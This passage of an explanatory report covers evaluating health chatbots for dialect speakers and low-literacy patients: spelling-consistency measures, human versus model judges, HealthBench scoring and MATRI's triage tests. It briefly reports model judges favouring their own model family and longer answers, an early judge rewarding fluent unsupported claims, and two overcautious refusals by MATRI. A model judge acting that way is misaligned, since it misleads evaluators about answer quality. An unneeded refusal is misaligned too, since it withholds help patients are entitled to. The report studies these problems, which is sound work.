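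One likely reason is that the rules don't cover the most common differences in Moroccan spelling. Alhafni and colleagues list the changes needed to turn ordinary spelling into CODA. In Cairo, two of the three most frequent are letter swaps that the competition rules also handle. In Rabat, the two most frequent are adding an alef and removing one, and the rules cover neither. The size of the gain therefore depends on how well the rules fit the dialect, and a small gain doesn't mean that its writers agree on spelling.

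Alkhder and colleagues also tried normalising only their translations, leaving the references unchanged. The score dropped from 20.80 to 15.49, although the translations were no worse in meaning. Evaluators should normalise both texts or neither, and report the score for each. A native speaker checked 60 translations by hand and found spelling errors in 2 and content errors in 19.

### Which spellings are mistakes?

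Even when a dialect has no standard spelling, an evaluator needs a way to tell a variant from a mistake. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for translating school maths problems into five dialects: any customary spelling is acceptable unless it affects readability, comprehension or meaning. The rule allows more than 20 spellings of the Egyptian word for "he does not say it", because all of them are clear. But confusing سأل ("asked") with سال ("leaked") is an error, because the small hamza sign above the middle letter changes the meaning.

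The competition rules would hide that error because they remove the hamza from both words. A chatbot could write that a wound "asked" instead of "leaked" without lowering its score. Evaluators should therefore look for spellings that change the meaning before they normalise the text, and count them as errors of semantic accuracy.

The rest of the rule depends on who has to read and understand the text. All of the translators and reviewers in the maths project had university degrees. Li and colleagues class "subtble opaciti may represent atelectasi" as harmless noise in a radiology report. That is fair for a radiologist, who knows the last word should be "atelectasis", a partly collapsed lung, but a patient who has never seen the word can't correct it. For health advice, people who read poorly should help decide which variants are harmless.

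### Measuring conformity and consistency

Abo Mokh and colleagues also ask translators to keep to one spelling for each recurring word in a dialect. This is a separate requirement from following a standard, and the two need separate measures:

- Conformity = words spelled according to the chosen standard ÷ all words checked
- Consistency = mentions that use the most common form of a word ÷ all mentions of that word

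To score consistency for a whole answer, an evaluator adds up both counts for every word that occurs more than once. An answer about magnesium in the Labadain-MedQA dataset uses *ne'ebé* four times, always in the official spelling. The table compares it with two invented alternatives:

| Four mentions of "which" | Conformity to the official spelling | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| *ne'ebé* every time | 100% | 100% |
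| *neebe* every time | 0% | 100% |
| *ne'ebé* twice, *neebe* once, *nebe* once | 50% | 50% |

The second version would be fully correct by the Dili Institute's standard, so a conformity score can't be interpreted unless the evaluator names the standard. Consistency has the opposite weakness, because a writer who makes the same mistake every time still scores well. Another pair in the dataset uses *vajanite* for "vaginitis" in both the question and the answer. The Portuguese word is *vaginite*, and Tetun writes this *g* as *j*, so the expected spelling is *vajinite*. The probable misspelling gets 100% for consistency, and stripping accents doesn't reveal it either.

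Consistency is the only fair test of spelling in dialectal Arabic. An evaluator can measure how closely a reply follows the Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA), but patients have not learned it and may find a reply that departs from it perfectly readable.

Neither measure detects the use of different names for the same thing. For example, the question about magnesium uses *ki'ik tebes* for a very low level and the answer uses *tun tebes*, both correctly spelled. An evaluator can also count names. Answer D, the plain reply about a child's diarrhoea, mentions the rehydration treatment five times, three times as "ORS" and twice as "packet". It never varies the spelling of either word, so its spelling consistency is 5 ÷ 5, or 100%. The most common name, however, accounts for only 3 of the 5 mentions, or 60%. If the three "ORS" mentions had instead been "ORS", "O.R.S." and "oral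 salts", that figure would fall to 40%.

The 60% score is a reason to check the passage, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. Using "ORS" for both the powder and the drink would raise the score to 100% but would also make the two easier to confuse. Explaining the connection once would be better: "The packet has ORS powder in it. Mix the powder with water to make the ORS drink."

Evaluators should also calculate consistency separately for medicines, symptoms and units of dose. An average over every repeated word in a long answer would hardly change if a medicine were spelled two ways, but it could drop sharply if a common word such as *ne'ebé* were spelled inconsistently, which would put no one at risk.

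### Effects on readers and speech software

None of these Tetun and Arabic studies tested whether inconsistent spelling slows readers down. It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that a slow reader could mistake two spellings of one medicine for two medicines. Research on dyslexia is related but does not answer the question. *Eye Movements of French Dyslexic Adults While Reading Texts*, for example, examines the effects of word length, word frequency and consistency. In reading research, consistency usually means how regularly letters correspond to sounds, and a word can be regular in that sense even if a chatbot spells it two ways.

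The studies did not test text-to-speech software either, so the effect of spelling on listeners is also uncertain. Speech software derives pronunciation from the letters, so it could read an unfamiliar variant as a different word or as nonsense. The spelling that is easiest to read may not produce the best pronunciation. Standard Arabic speech software would probably pronounce the CODA spelling of "heart" with a *q*, which people in Beirut don't use in that word, whereas the spelling by sound might sound closer to what they say. A chatbot could display one spelling and send another to the speech software.

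Researchers could test both questions fairly cheaply. They could give one group of weak readers an answer that spells each medicine the same way throughout, give another group the same answer with one medicine spelled two ways, and ask both groups how many medicines the child should get. For speech, they could play audio of both spellings to people from the region and ask them to repeat what they heard.

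## Who judges the answers: clinicians, patients and language models

Ratings of a reply's accuracy, readability and register often depend on who gives them. Doctors are expensive and patients are hard to recruit, so many evaluators use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the cost of a doctor's rating in Rwanda at $9.17 per answer, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive of five model judges.

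### Real questions from cataract patients

A model judge has an easier job when it can compare each reply with an answer that a doctor has approved. Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram (2024), in *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*, tested this with 749 questions that cataract patients and their relatives had sent to a large Indian hospital's WhatsApp chatbot. Of these, 666 were in English and the rest in Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu. The researchers put them to 24 models, all now out of date, and gave each model the same passages from the hospital's documents. GPT-4o then scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 on four metrics:

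- factual correctness: whether details such as numbers, dates and medicine names are right
- semantic similarity: whether the answer means the same as the doctor-approved one
- coherence: whether it combines the passages into a sensible reply
- conciseness: whether it avoids repetition and unnecessary detail

Two doctors set the weights for the overall score and gave the most weight to factual correctness. This was wise, because an answer can be concise but useless. For example, one Telugu model averaged 1.71 for conciseness and 0.00 for factual correctness.

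Many questions contained misspellings or local words. When someone asked about "saving", meaning shaving, one model answered that the patient "should not be saved for more than 15 days". Most models correctly interpreted "kanna operation" (*kanna* means "eye" in Tamil) and "sugar" for diabetes, but they misinterpreted rarer words. One person asked, "In how many days can a patient take Karwat?", using the Hindi word for turning over in bed. One model replied that the patient could start cooking after a week, another replied that the question was unrelated to cataract surgery, and a third warned about children coming near.

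The reply about cooking is clear, short and plausible. A judge who didn't know the word *karwat* could easily approve it, unless the doctor-approved answer showed that the question was about something else. That answer helps only if whoever prepares it understands the question. Gumma and colleagues read "Sarjere is don mam?" as a question about being discharged, but it could also mean "Surgery is done, ma'am?"

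To check the judge, native speakers rated five of the models on semantic similarity. In English, Hindi, Kannada and Tamil, they ranked the five exactly as GPT-4o did. There are good reasons for this. Both had the approved answer in front of them, the models differed widely in quality, and averages hide mistakes on single answers. Only the Telugu rankings differed:

| Model | People's average score | GPT-4o's average score |
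|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.31 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Navarasa 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Navarasa, a model trained for Indian languages, tied for third when people rated the answers and came last when GPT-4o did. The averages are consistent with a set of 13 questions, which would mean people gave Navarasa five points in total and GPT-4o gave it one. Different scores on just two answers could explain that gap. With one rater per answer, we can't tell whether GPT-4o reads Telugu less well than the other languages or the human raters were generous.

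The dataset also made the judge's work easier, because Gumma and colleagues kept only questions for which a doctor had approved GPT-4's draft answer without changes. This excluded the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

### People preferred Qwen3, GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M

Model judges do worse without an approved answer. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe a 2025 project in which they interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work in health, most of which had already run chatbots. From their advice, the researchers drew up four criteria for raters without medical training, who answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to each:

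| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Clarity and fluency | Is the language clear, grammatical and easy to understand? |
| Helpfulness and relevance | Does the answer address the question and give useful information? |
| Accuracy (general perception) | Does the information seem trustworthy and correct? |
| Completeness and conciseness | Is there enough detail without padding or repetition? |

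Fifteen people wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, based on their own lives. One had dengue and wanted to know whether papaya leaves would help. Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers and two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the answers and chose the better one from each pair.

People preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M in all three languages. According to one caption in the paper, model judges in general preferred Sarvam-M, but Sarvam-M as a judge preferred Qwen3's answers to its own. Human and model judges all ranked Llama last. A model judge may therefore be good enough to rule out a clearly weaker chatbot but not to choose between two good ones.

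The model judges also gave nearly everything close to full marks. In *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*, GPT-4o's average score had been no higher than people's in 24 of 25 comparisons. The questions and criteria were different, but GPT-4o most likely gave higher marks this time because it had no approved answer to show what was missing or wrong. Hamna and colleagues report that people penalised missing information and subtle errors that the model judges tended to overlook.

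### Why a steady judge can be wrong

Relative to their averages, people's scores varied about four times as much as the model judges' scores. Hamna and colleagues treat this as a difference in consistency, but they measured variation across different answers, which should get different scores if some are better than others. A judge that gave every answer full marks would show no variation and would rate answer B, which leaves out a child's danger signs, as highly as answer D, which includes them.

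An evaluator has to show the judge the same answer twice to measure consistency. She can test validity (whether the score reflects the quality it is meant to) by introducing a fault. Deleting the danger signs from answer D should sharply lower its completeness score, while replacing "straight away" with "at once" should barely change it. The wider spread of people's scores doesn't prove that people would pass this test, since some of the spread may come from tiredness or from differences in how strict the raters are.

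These raters were also not patients with low literacy. Fifteen people wrote questions, and 12 of them also rated answers. Only one of the 15 had stopped at high school, and all 15 used chatbots regularly. Participants said accuracy was hard to rate, even as a general impression, and were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness.

### Women and clinicians rate the same pregnancy advice

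Patients and professionals can disagree about an answer because they notice different things. In *Evaluating a retrieval-augmented pregnancy chatbot* (September 2025), Valan and Venugopal asked 119 women and 29 doctors to rate the same answers from DIAN, a chatbot based on the British National Health Service's pregnancy guide. The article's text doesn't name the language model behind DIAN. Both groups rated comprehensibility (a clear and logical explanation), accuracy, and readability (words and sentences suited to someone who had not finished high school) on a four-point scale.

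The two groups gave similar ratings on diet, mental wellbeing and complications in pregnancy. They differed on care after birth:

| Quality | Who rated it higher | How often, in random pairs of one woman and one doctor | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Women | 65% | 0.012 | 0.144 |
| Accuracy | Women | 64% | 0.018 | 0.216 |
| Readability | Doctors | 66% | 0.008 | 0.096 |

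(The percentages count a tie as half.)

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups agreed, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Valan and Venugopal made 12 comparisons, which, if independent, would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result by chance alone. After they corrected for this, none of the three differences remained significant. The article still presents them as real, and its methods section describes a milder correction, under which the differences in comprehensibility and readability would barely remain significant. The disagreement is therefore plausible but far from established.

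If this difference is real, the women could follow the advice but found the wording harder than the doctors expected. The women had no medical background and could only say whether the advice seemed right, so their accuracy ratings measure trust. Averaging the ratings of all 148 people would give the women 80% of the weight on medical accuracy. It makes more sense to use the doctors' ratings for accuracy and the women's for readability.

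Even the women's readability ratings may be too favourable for patients with low literacy, because all the women could read English and 46% had a university education.

### Doctors and models in Rwanda

One of the most favourable results for health chatbots outside rich countries also rests on doctors' ratings. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, *Nature Health*, February 2026) used 5,609 questions that 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded in Kinyarwanda, after unusable recordings were excluded. Local general practitioners and nurses answered the questions, as did five models: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model. Newer models have since replaced all five.

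Six senior doctors then rated the answers to about 500 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 metrics. Eight concerned the medical content:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- correct knowledge
- logical reasoning
- irrelevant content
- missing information
- how severe any harm could be
- how likely harm was

The other three were clear communication, understanding of local context and demographic bias.

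In English, Gemini averaged 4.56 and beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points per metric. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable, but the other four models still beat the clinicians, though they scored 0.15 points lower than in English. These scores are strong evidence that senior doctors thought the models' answers were better. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of judge in Kenya, with panels of physicians who did not know who had written each answer.

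No patient or community health worker rated any of the Rwandan answers. Doctors rated clear communication by whether the structure and tone suited the intended audience, so they were guessing what would suit a health worker with much less training.

Length may have affected the result. The general practitioners' answers scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for not leaving out important information, and Rutunda and colleagues suspect that the doctors favoured the models' fuller, more structured answers. However, the Indian organisations told Hamna and colleagues that community health workers tended to prefer concise answers, whereas patients and caregivers wanted longer, more reassuring ones. The organisations were describing their experience rather than measured preferences, and Rwandan health workers may differ. Still, a panel of health workers might have rated the clinicians'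 short replies higher.

Patients who read slowly need shorter answers than other patients may want. The Indian criterion combines completeness and conciseness, so a rater who answers "somewhat" could mean that an answer is too short or too long. Evaluators should score the two separately and say who the reader is.

The Rwandan doctors' final scores also agree more closely than their initial ones did. Two doctors rated each answer independently, then met to discuss any scores more than one point apart. Rutunda and colleagues removed 18 questions on which the doctors could not resolve their disagreements. Discussion can correct careless ratings, but it hides how often the doctors disagreed at first, and dropping those 18 questions removed some of the hardest cases to judge.

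### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two judges give the same score. It can look impressive when the judges hardly agree on what matters. Suppose a doctor and a model judge each pass 90 of 100 answers:

| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor passes | 83 | 7 |
| Doctor fails | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86 answers. But if each had picked 10 answers to fail at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

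- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This low value justifies caution about using the model as a judge, because it caught only three of the ten answers that the doctor failed.

Correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. A judge who always scores one point below the doctor never agrees with her exactly, but their scores correlate perfectly. In the Indian benchmark, the two model judges' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other and at about 0.13 with people's scores. A model judge's scores therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

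Kendall's tau compares the order in which two judges rank answers. It is 1 if they put every pair in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. Williams and colleagues calculated both kappa and tau on the Rwandan answers, using six clinicians and five model judges: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-OSS and MedGemma.

| Pair of judges | Average kappa | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | 0.90 | 0.85 |
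| Two different models | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| A model and a clinician | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The clinicians agreed with one another only modestly, so no model could be expected to match all of them. The models agreed with one another more, partly because they all tended to miss demographic bias. Nearly all their scores for demographic bias on about 3,000 answers were perfect, though the clinicians found some bias. Adding more models of this kind to a panel would make its verdict look more certain without making it more accurate. The best weighted combination of models matched the clinicians on 5 of the 11 metrics, compared with 4 for Claude alone.

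Model judges also differ in strictness. The odds that GPT-5 would rate an answer higher than clinicians did were 0.33, whereas for Gemini they were 5.81. A ministry that required an average score of 4 might approve a chatbot with Gemini as the judge and reject it with GPT-5. The judges' strictness also varied by metric and language. GPT-5 was harsher in Kinyarwanda than in English, while MedGemma was more lenient. Evaluators therefore have to work out any correction separately for each metric and language.

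### Length, family and style

Most of the model judges favoured long answers more than clinicians did. Williams and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a higher rating rose when an answer was longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in length. The last column applies their estimates to an answer that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of a high rating:

| Judge | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a high rating for the longer answer |
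|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

All the judges rated the same answers, so differences in how strongly they preferred length reflect the judges, even though longer answers may be better because they have room for more warnings. Claude came closest to the clinicians overall but had the second-strongest preference for length, so good average agreement does not rule out a bias. The model judges also penalized unnecessary content less than missing content, which is a serious fault when the answers are for slow readers. An evaluator can test for this by adding two sentences of sympathy to answer D and repeating one of its instructions. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding length.

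Some language models rate answers from their own model family more highly. The odds of a higher rating for these answers were 1.66 times as high with Gemini as the judge and 1.23 times as high with GPT-5, while MedGemma rated its own family's answers lower. Clinicians apparently favoured answers by fellow clinicians even more, with an odds ratio of 2.65. That is hard to reconcile with the February study, in which doctors scored the models' answers higher, unless the newer estimate adjusts for something else, such as length.

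There is less evidence on style. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 explained diagnoses to imaginary patients, and each model then rated both sets of explanations for empathy from 1 to 3. The two models' ratings correlated at less than 0.5. GPT-4o gave scores about 0.3 points higher than Claude 3.7 for emotional warmth and rated its own answers especially high.

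The study's finding about patient age depended on which model judged the explanations. GPT-4o rated explanations for middle-aged people as less warm than those for children and older people, while Claude's ratings did not differ significantly by age. Both models are old, but the same problem could affect any register score that relies on one model's ratings of tone.

### Which judge for which dimension

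No one group can judge all four dimensions well. A sensible division of labour is:

| Dimension | Who should decide | Where software or a model judge can help |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic accuracy | Clinicians who know the local setting | Checking answers against a list of essential claims that clinicians have written |
| Readability | Intended readers, including weak readers | Flagging long sentences and unexplained terms |
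| Register | People from the patients' community | Detecting the wrong language or script |
| Orthographic consistency | Native readers, with a clinician where a spelling could change the meaning | Counting the variants of each word |

Comprehension tests are better evidence of readability than patients' opinions. Patients can judge register by saying whether a word is familiar or an instruction sounds rude. Clinicians should remove inaccurate answers before patients judge the rest, because many people in Bangalore preferred a chatbot that prescribed what they expected.

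Evaluators should calibrate a model judge before using it, as the MATRI developers did, and keep checking it afterwards. Hamna and colleagues suggest letting model judges do most of the work while people check the riskiest decisions. This could save a great deal of money, but people must also check answers that the model has passed. In the example of 100 answers, reviewing only the ten that the model failed would find three of the ten that the doctor failed. The other seven are among the 90 that the model passed, and a doctor who checked 30 of those at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

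## One total score or separate tests: HealthBench and MATRI

Once clinicians, patients and software have each judged their part of an answer, the evaluator must decide whether to combine the results. An aggregation rule turns scores on several dimensions into one score or one pass/fail verdict. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, combines everything into a single score. The developers of MATRI, a maternal-health chatbot in India, tested its parts separately and published no total.

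### How HealthBench adds up points

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and the model has to answer the last message in each. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test hosted by the British government. The test has more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things an answer shouldn't do. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The judge in OpenAI's original version was GPT-4.1, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

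- Score for one answer = points for all the criteria it meets, positive and negative ÷ total points of the positive criteria

The overall score is the average across conversations. One answer can score below zero, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that only the final average is limited to the range 0 to 1. This is a good choice because it keeps the full penalty for a dangerous answer. If nine answers score 80% and a dangerous one scores −50%, the average is 67%. Raising the dangerous answer to zero first would increase the average to 72%.

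Every criterion belongs to one of five axes. The descriptions below follow *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), and the shares come from Inspect Evals:

| Axis | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the essential information, including risks and next steps | 39% |
| Accuracy | Correct facts, and honesty about uncertainty | 33% |
| Context awareness | Fit with the user's role, region and earlier messages; asking questions when necessary | 16% |
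| Communication quality | Clear, well structured, easy for the intended user to understand | 8% |
| Instruction following | Doing what the user asked, such as using a certain format | 4% |

Accuracy and completeness together correspond to semantic accuracy and make up 72% of the criteria. Communication quality, which combines readability with register, makes up 8%, and no axis covers spelling. Conversations have about ten criteria each, so they average less than one communication criterion, and roughly a fifth or more of them can't have any. In those conversations, hard wording doesn't lower the score unless another criterion covers it. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a system for training models to support hospital decisions, uses almost the same formula but requires at least one criterion for every axis.

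### How an unreadable answer can score 91%

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, and she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why people need insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
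| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

The positive points add up to 22. An answer that does all four useful things but is far too technical scores 20 ÷ 22, or 91%. It gets all 7 points for the monitoring instructions even if the woman can't follow it and so won't know how to recognise low blood sugar. An answer that is easy to read but contains invented clinical information scores 14 ÷ 22, or 64%, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous.

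Two points is a small penalty, but typical for this kind of rubric. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes software that writes rubrics with the same range of points. Its instructions reserve 8 to 10 points for items critical to safety or accuracy and allow only 1 to 3 for communication style. Such a low weight makes sense for politeness, but much less for whether a mother can understand when to take her child to a clinic.

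HealthBench does test whether the model matches its language to what the user knows, which is the main focus of 919 of its 5,000 conversations. Evaluators can also calculate a separate score for each axis. In the insulin example, the overly technical answer gets 4 of 6 points for communication, or 67%, which is a much clearer warning than 91%. Even 67% overstates the quality of its wording, because the 6 points are for addressing the fear of needles.

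### Length, newer versions and current scores

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length in the system card (a safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the original HealthBench, a longer answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 extra characters, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate.

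The card also gives scores for three variants. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, and HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.5, unadjusted | GPT-6 Astra, unadjusted | GPT-5.5, adjusted | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 58.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
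| Hard | 33.8 | 34.2 | 31.5 | 36.6 |
| Consensus | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Professional | 57.2 | 68.2 | 51.8 | 64.7 |

On the original test, GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the adjustment reverses their order. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 1,760. Shorter answers are welcome, but GPT-6 Astra's are still about three times the 600-character limit Mittal and colleagues set for their WhatsApp chatbots.

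The adjustment rewards short answers, whatever the reason they are short. Answer D, the plain reply about a child's diarrhoea, has about 550 characters and would gain 8.7 points. Answer B has only about 260 because it leaves out the danger signs, and it would gain 10.4. B would normally lose far more than those extra 1.7 points for being incomplete, but only if its rubric has a criterion for danger signs.

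OpenAI now thinks that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and it recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports HealthBench Professional scores of 43.7 for physicians' answers and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in a product for clinicians. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an additional benchmark for conversations about mental health. HealthBench Professional is a poor fit for evaluating advice to patients with low literacy, because a model could keep improving at clinicians' tasks without its answers to patients becoming any easier to read.

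### MATRI's triage test

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in English, Hindi and Assamese. Triage software first applies fixed rules, such as one for "heavy bleeding", and compares each message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. If the message seems to describe an emergency, the user gets a reply that experts wrote in advance. Otherwise the chatbot looks up passages in Indian health guidelines, and a language model writes an answer from them. The model also labels how urgent the message is, which can still trigger one of the experts' replies.

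To test triage, the project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each as needing emergency care, same-day care or neither. The researchers turned these into 150 test messages in each language. MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 messages that needed care, which gives the 88.5% "emergency recall" in the paper's abstract. Its precision was 90.9%.

That recall figure counts any escalation as a success, even if the urgency is wrong. MATRI chose the right one of the three levels in only 66.4% of cases. Combining the paper's figures shows where the errors were:

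| Correct level | Messages | Escalated | Given the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 135 | 131 (97%) | 117 (87%) |
| Same-day care | 135 | 108 (80%) | 26 (19%) |
| Neither | 180 | 24 (13%) | 156 (87%) |

MATRI rarely missed an emergency, which matters most. But it classified most women who needed same-day care as either emergencies or not urgent. Jha and colleagues reasonably prefer unnecessary escalation to missed emergencies. Still, a woman may pay for an unnecessary night-time journey to a distant hospital, and she may ignore the next warning.

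Testing the stages separately also showed that the triage software produced only 103 of the 263 escalations. The check after the model had written its answer produced the other 160. Without that check, MATRI would have caught at most 38% of the women who needed care, so its safety depends heavily on the language model. The tests used GPT-4-Turbo, but the chatbot went live in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 88.5% may not apply to the live version.

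The test messages were also written from tidy profiles. Among 781 real questions from an existing WhatsApp service, 17 triggered one of the experts' replies. Three maternal-health experts reviewed those 17 and agreed with 15, including all four emergencies. The two mistakes were overcautious refusals. This is a useful check on false alarms, but it can't reveal missed emergencies, which would be among the other 764 questions.

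### When a better search doesn't give a better answer

Jha and colleagues tested the search for guideline passages on 100 artificial questions, with an average of 6.5 passages per question containing part of the answer. In the version they chose, the first ten results included at least one useful passage for 88% of the questions, but only 43% of all the useful passages. An answer could therefore match its source but omit an exception that appears on another page.

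A rival method of ranking the passages did better on both measures, at 90% and 48%. Jha and colleagues rejected it because its final answers to real questions scored slightly worse for correctness and completeness. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either choice was defensible. A better score at one stage does not guarantee a better final answer, so anyone who tests the stages separately also has to test the full system.

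### Thirteen criteria for 781 questions

For the test of complete answers, Gemini Pro acted as the judge and scored replies to all 781 real questions on 13 criteria, from 1 (excellent) to 3 (problematic). These are the averages for the version that looks up guidelines, without and with triage:

| Criterion | Without triage | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Completeness | 1.71 | 1.74 |
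| Clarity | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Avoiding unnecessary information | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Handling off-topic questions | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Language match | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Tone | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Handling crises | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Avoiding prohibited content | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Following safety guidelines | 1.43 | 1.36 |

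Two of the 13 criteria are directly about language. Clarity means using simple, easy words, and language match means replying in the language of the question. Tone, cultural appropriateness and unnecessary information also affect how a reply reads. No criterion covers spelling or script, so a reply in romanised Hindi to a question in Devanagari could get full marks for language match. The project's earliest rubric defined clear language as understandable to people of average literacy, which is too low a standard for a service whose users often have low health literacy.

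Triage improved the average of all 13 criteria from 1.25 to 1.21 (lower is better) but made language match worse. A single total would have shown only the improvement. Jha and colleagues explain that the experts' replies existed only in English at first, so a woman who wrote in Assamese that she was bleeding heavily would have received her instructions in English. These replies can't fully explain the decline, because seventeen of them could worsen the language-match average by at most 0.04, and it worsened by 0.07.

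### Why the early judge disagreed with experts

Early versions of the judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time, for two reasons. The judge penalised answers that expressed uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong, apparently because it differed from what the model had learned elsewhere.

Jha and colleagues then gave the judge the guideline passages that the chatbot had used, and told it to check whether these supported each claim instead of relying on its own knowledge. They report that this brought the judge much closer to what the experts wanted, but they give no new percentage.

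The change suits a chatbot that should follow national guidelines, though an answer that repeats an outdated guideline will still pass. The judge had no passages for the versions of MATRI that didn't look anything up. Those versions scored 1.46 to 1.52 for correctness and the full system scored 1.39, but the judge wasn't applying quite the same standard to both.

### The clinicians' review of 59 answers

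The three experts also reviewed 59 ordinary informational answers, most of which had two or three reviewers. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Communication quality | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Localisation (translation and cultural fit) | 0.34 | 0.37 |

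The judge and the experts agreed on communication quality hardly more than chance would produce, partly because they were rating different things. The experts considered whether an average reader could follow the answer, and whether it was concise and free of unexplained jargon. The researchers compared these ratings with the average of the judge's scores for completeness and tone, leaving out its score for clarity. MATRI's good clarity score of 1.16 was therefore not checked against the experts' ratings.

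A bad comparison can't explain why the experts disagreed with one another, since they all used the same definition. Jha and colleagues point out that the judge's scores were typically only 0.40 points from the experts' average, about as close as the experts were to each other. But raters who give nearly everything a good score will be close even if they never pick out the same bad answers.

### What the WhatsApp pilot can show

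From 27 February 2026, the service randomly assigned new users to MATRI or to its older question-answering system. The main analysis covers 29,999 people over their first 14 days. About a fifth of each group sent at least one substantive message, but MATRI users sent an average of 1.14, compared with 0.73 for the others. MATRI users were also more likely to return on another day (8.7% compared with 7.4%).

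Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that MATRI made people write more. It also received 1.58 times as many messages per user about specific symptoms, which gives it more chances to detect an emergency. But people may write more because an answer was useful or because they didn't understand it. For example, a woman who asks twice what "preeclampsia" means adds two messages to the total. Jha and colleagues say that engagement doesn't establish better knowledge, behaviour or health.

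Such a pilot would be far more informative if the service also asked a random sample of users in both groups what they planned to do next and had clinicians compare their replies with the advice, as in teach-back.

### Five aggregation rules and four answers

MATRI's results form a profile with no total. HealthBench's score is a weighted average, in which the points act as weights. Other rules multiply the scores, take the lowest one or set a minimum for each. To compare them, suppose an evaluator gives the four replies about a child's diarrhoea these scores, all invented, from 0 to 1:

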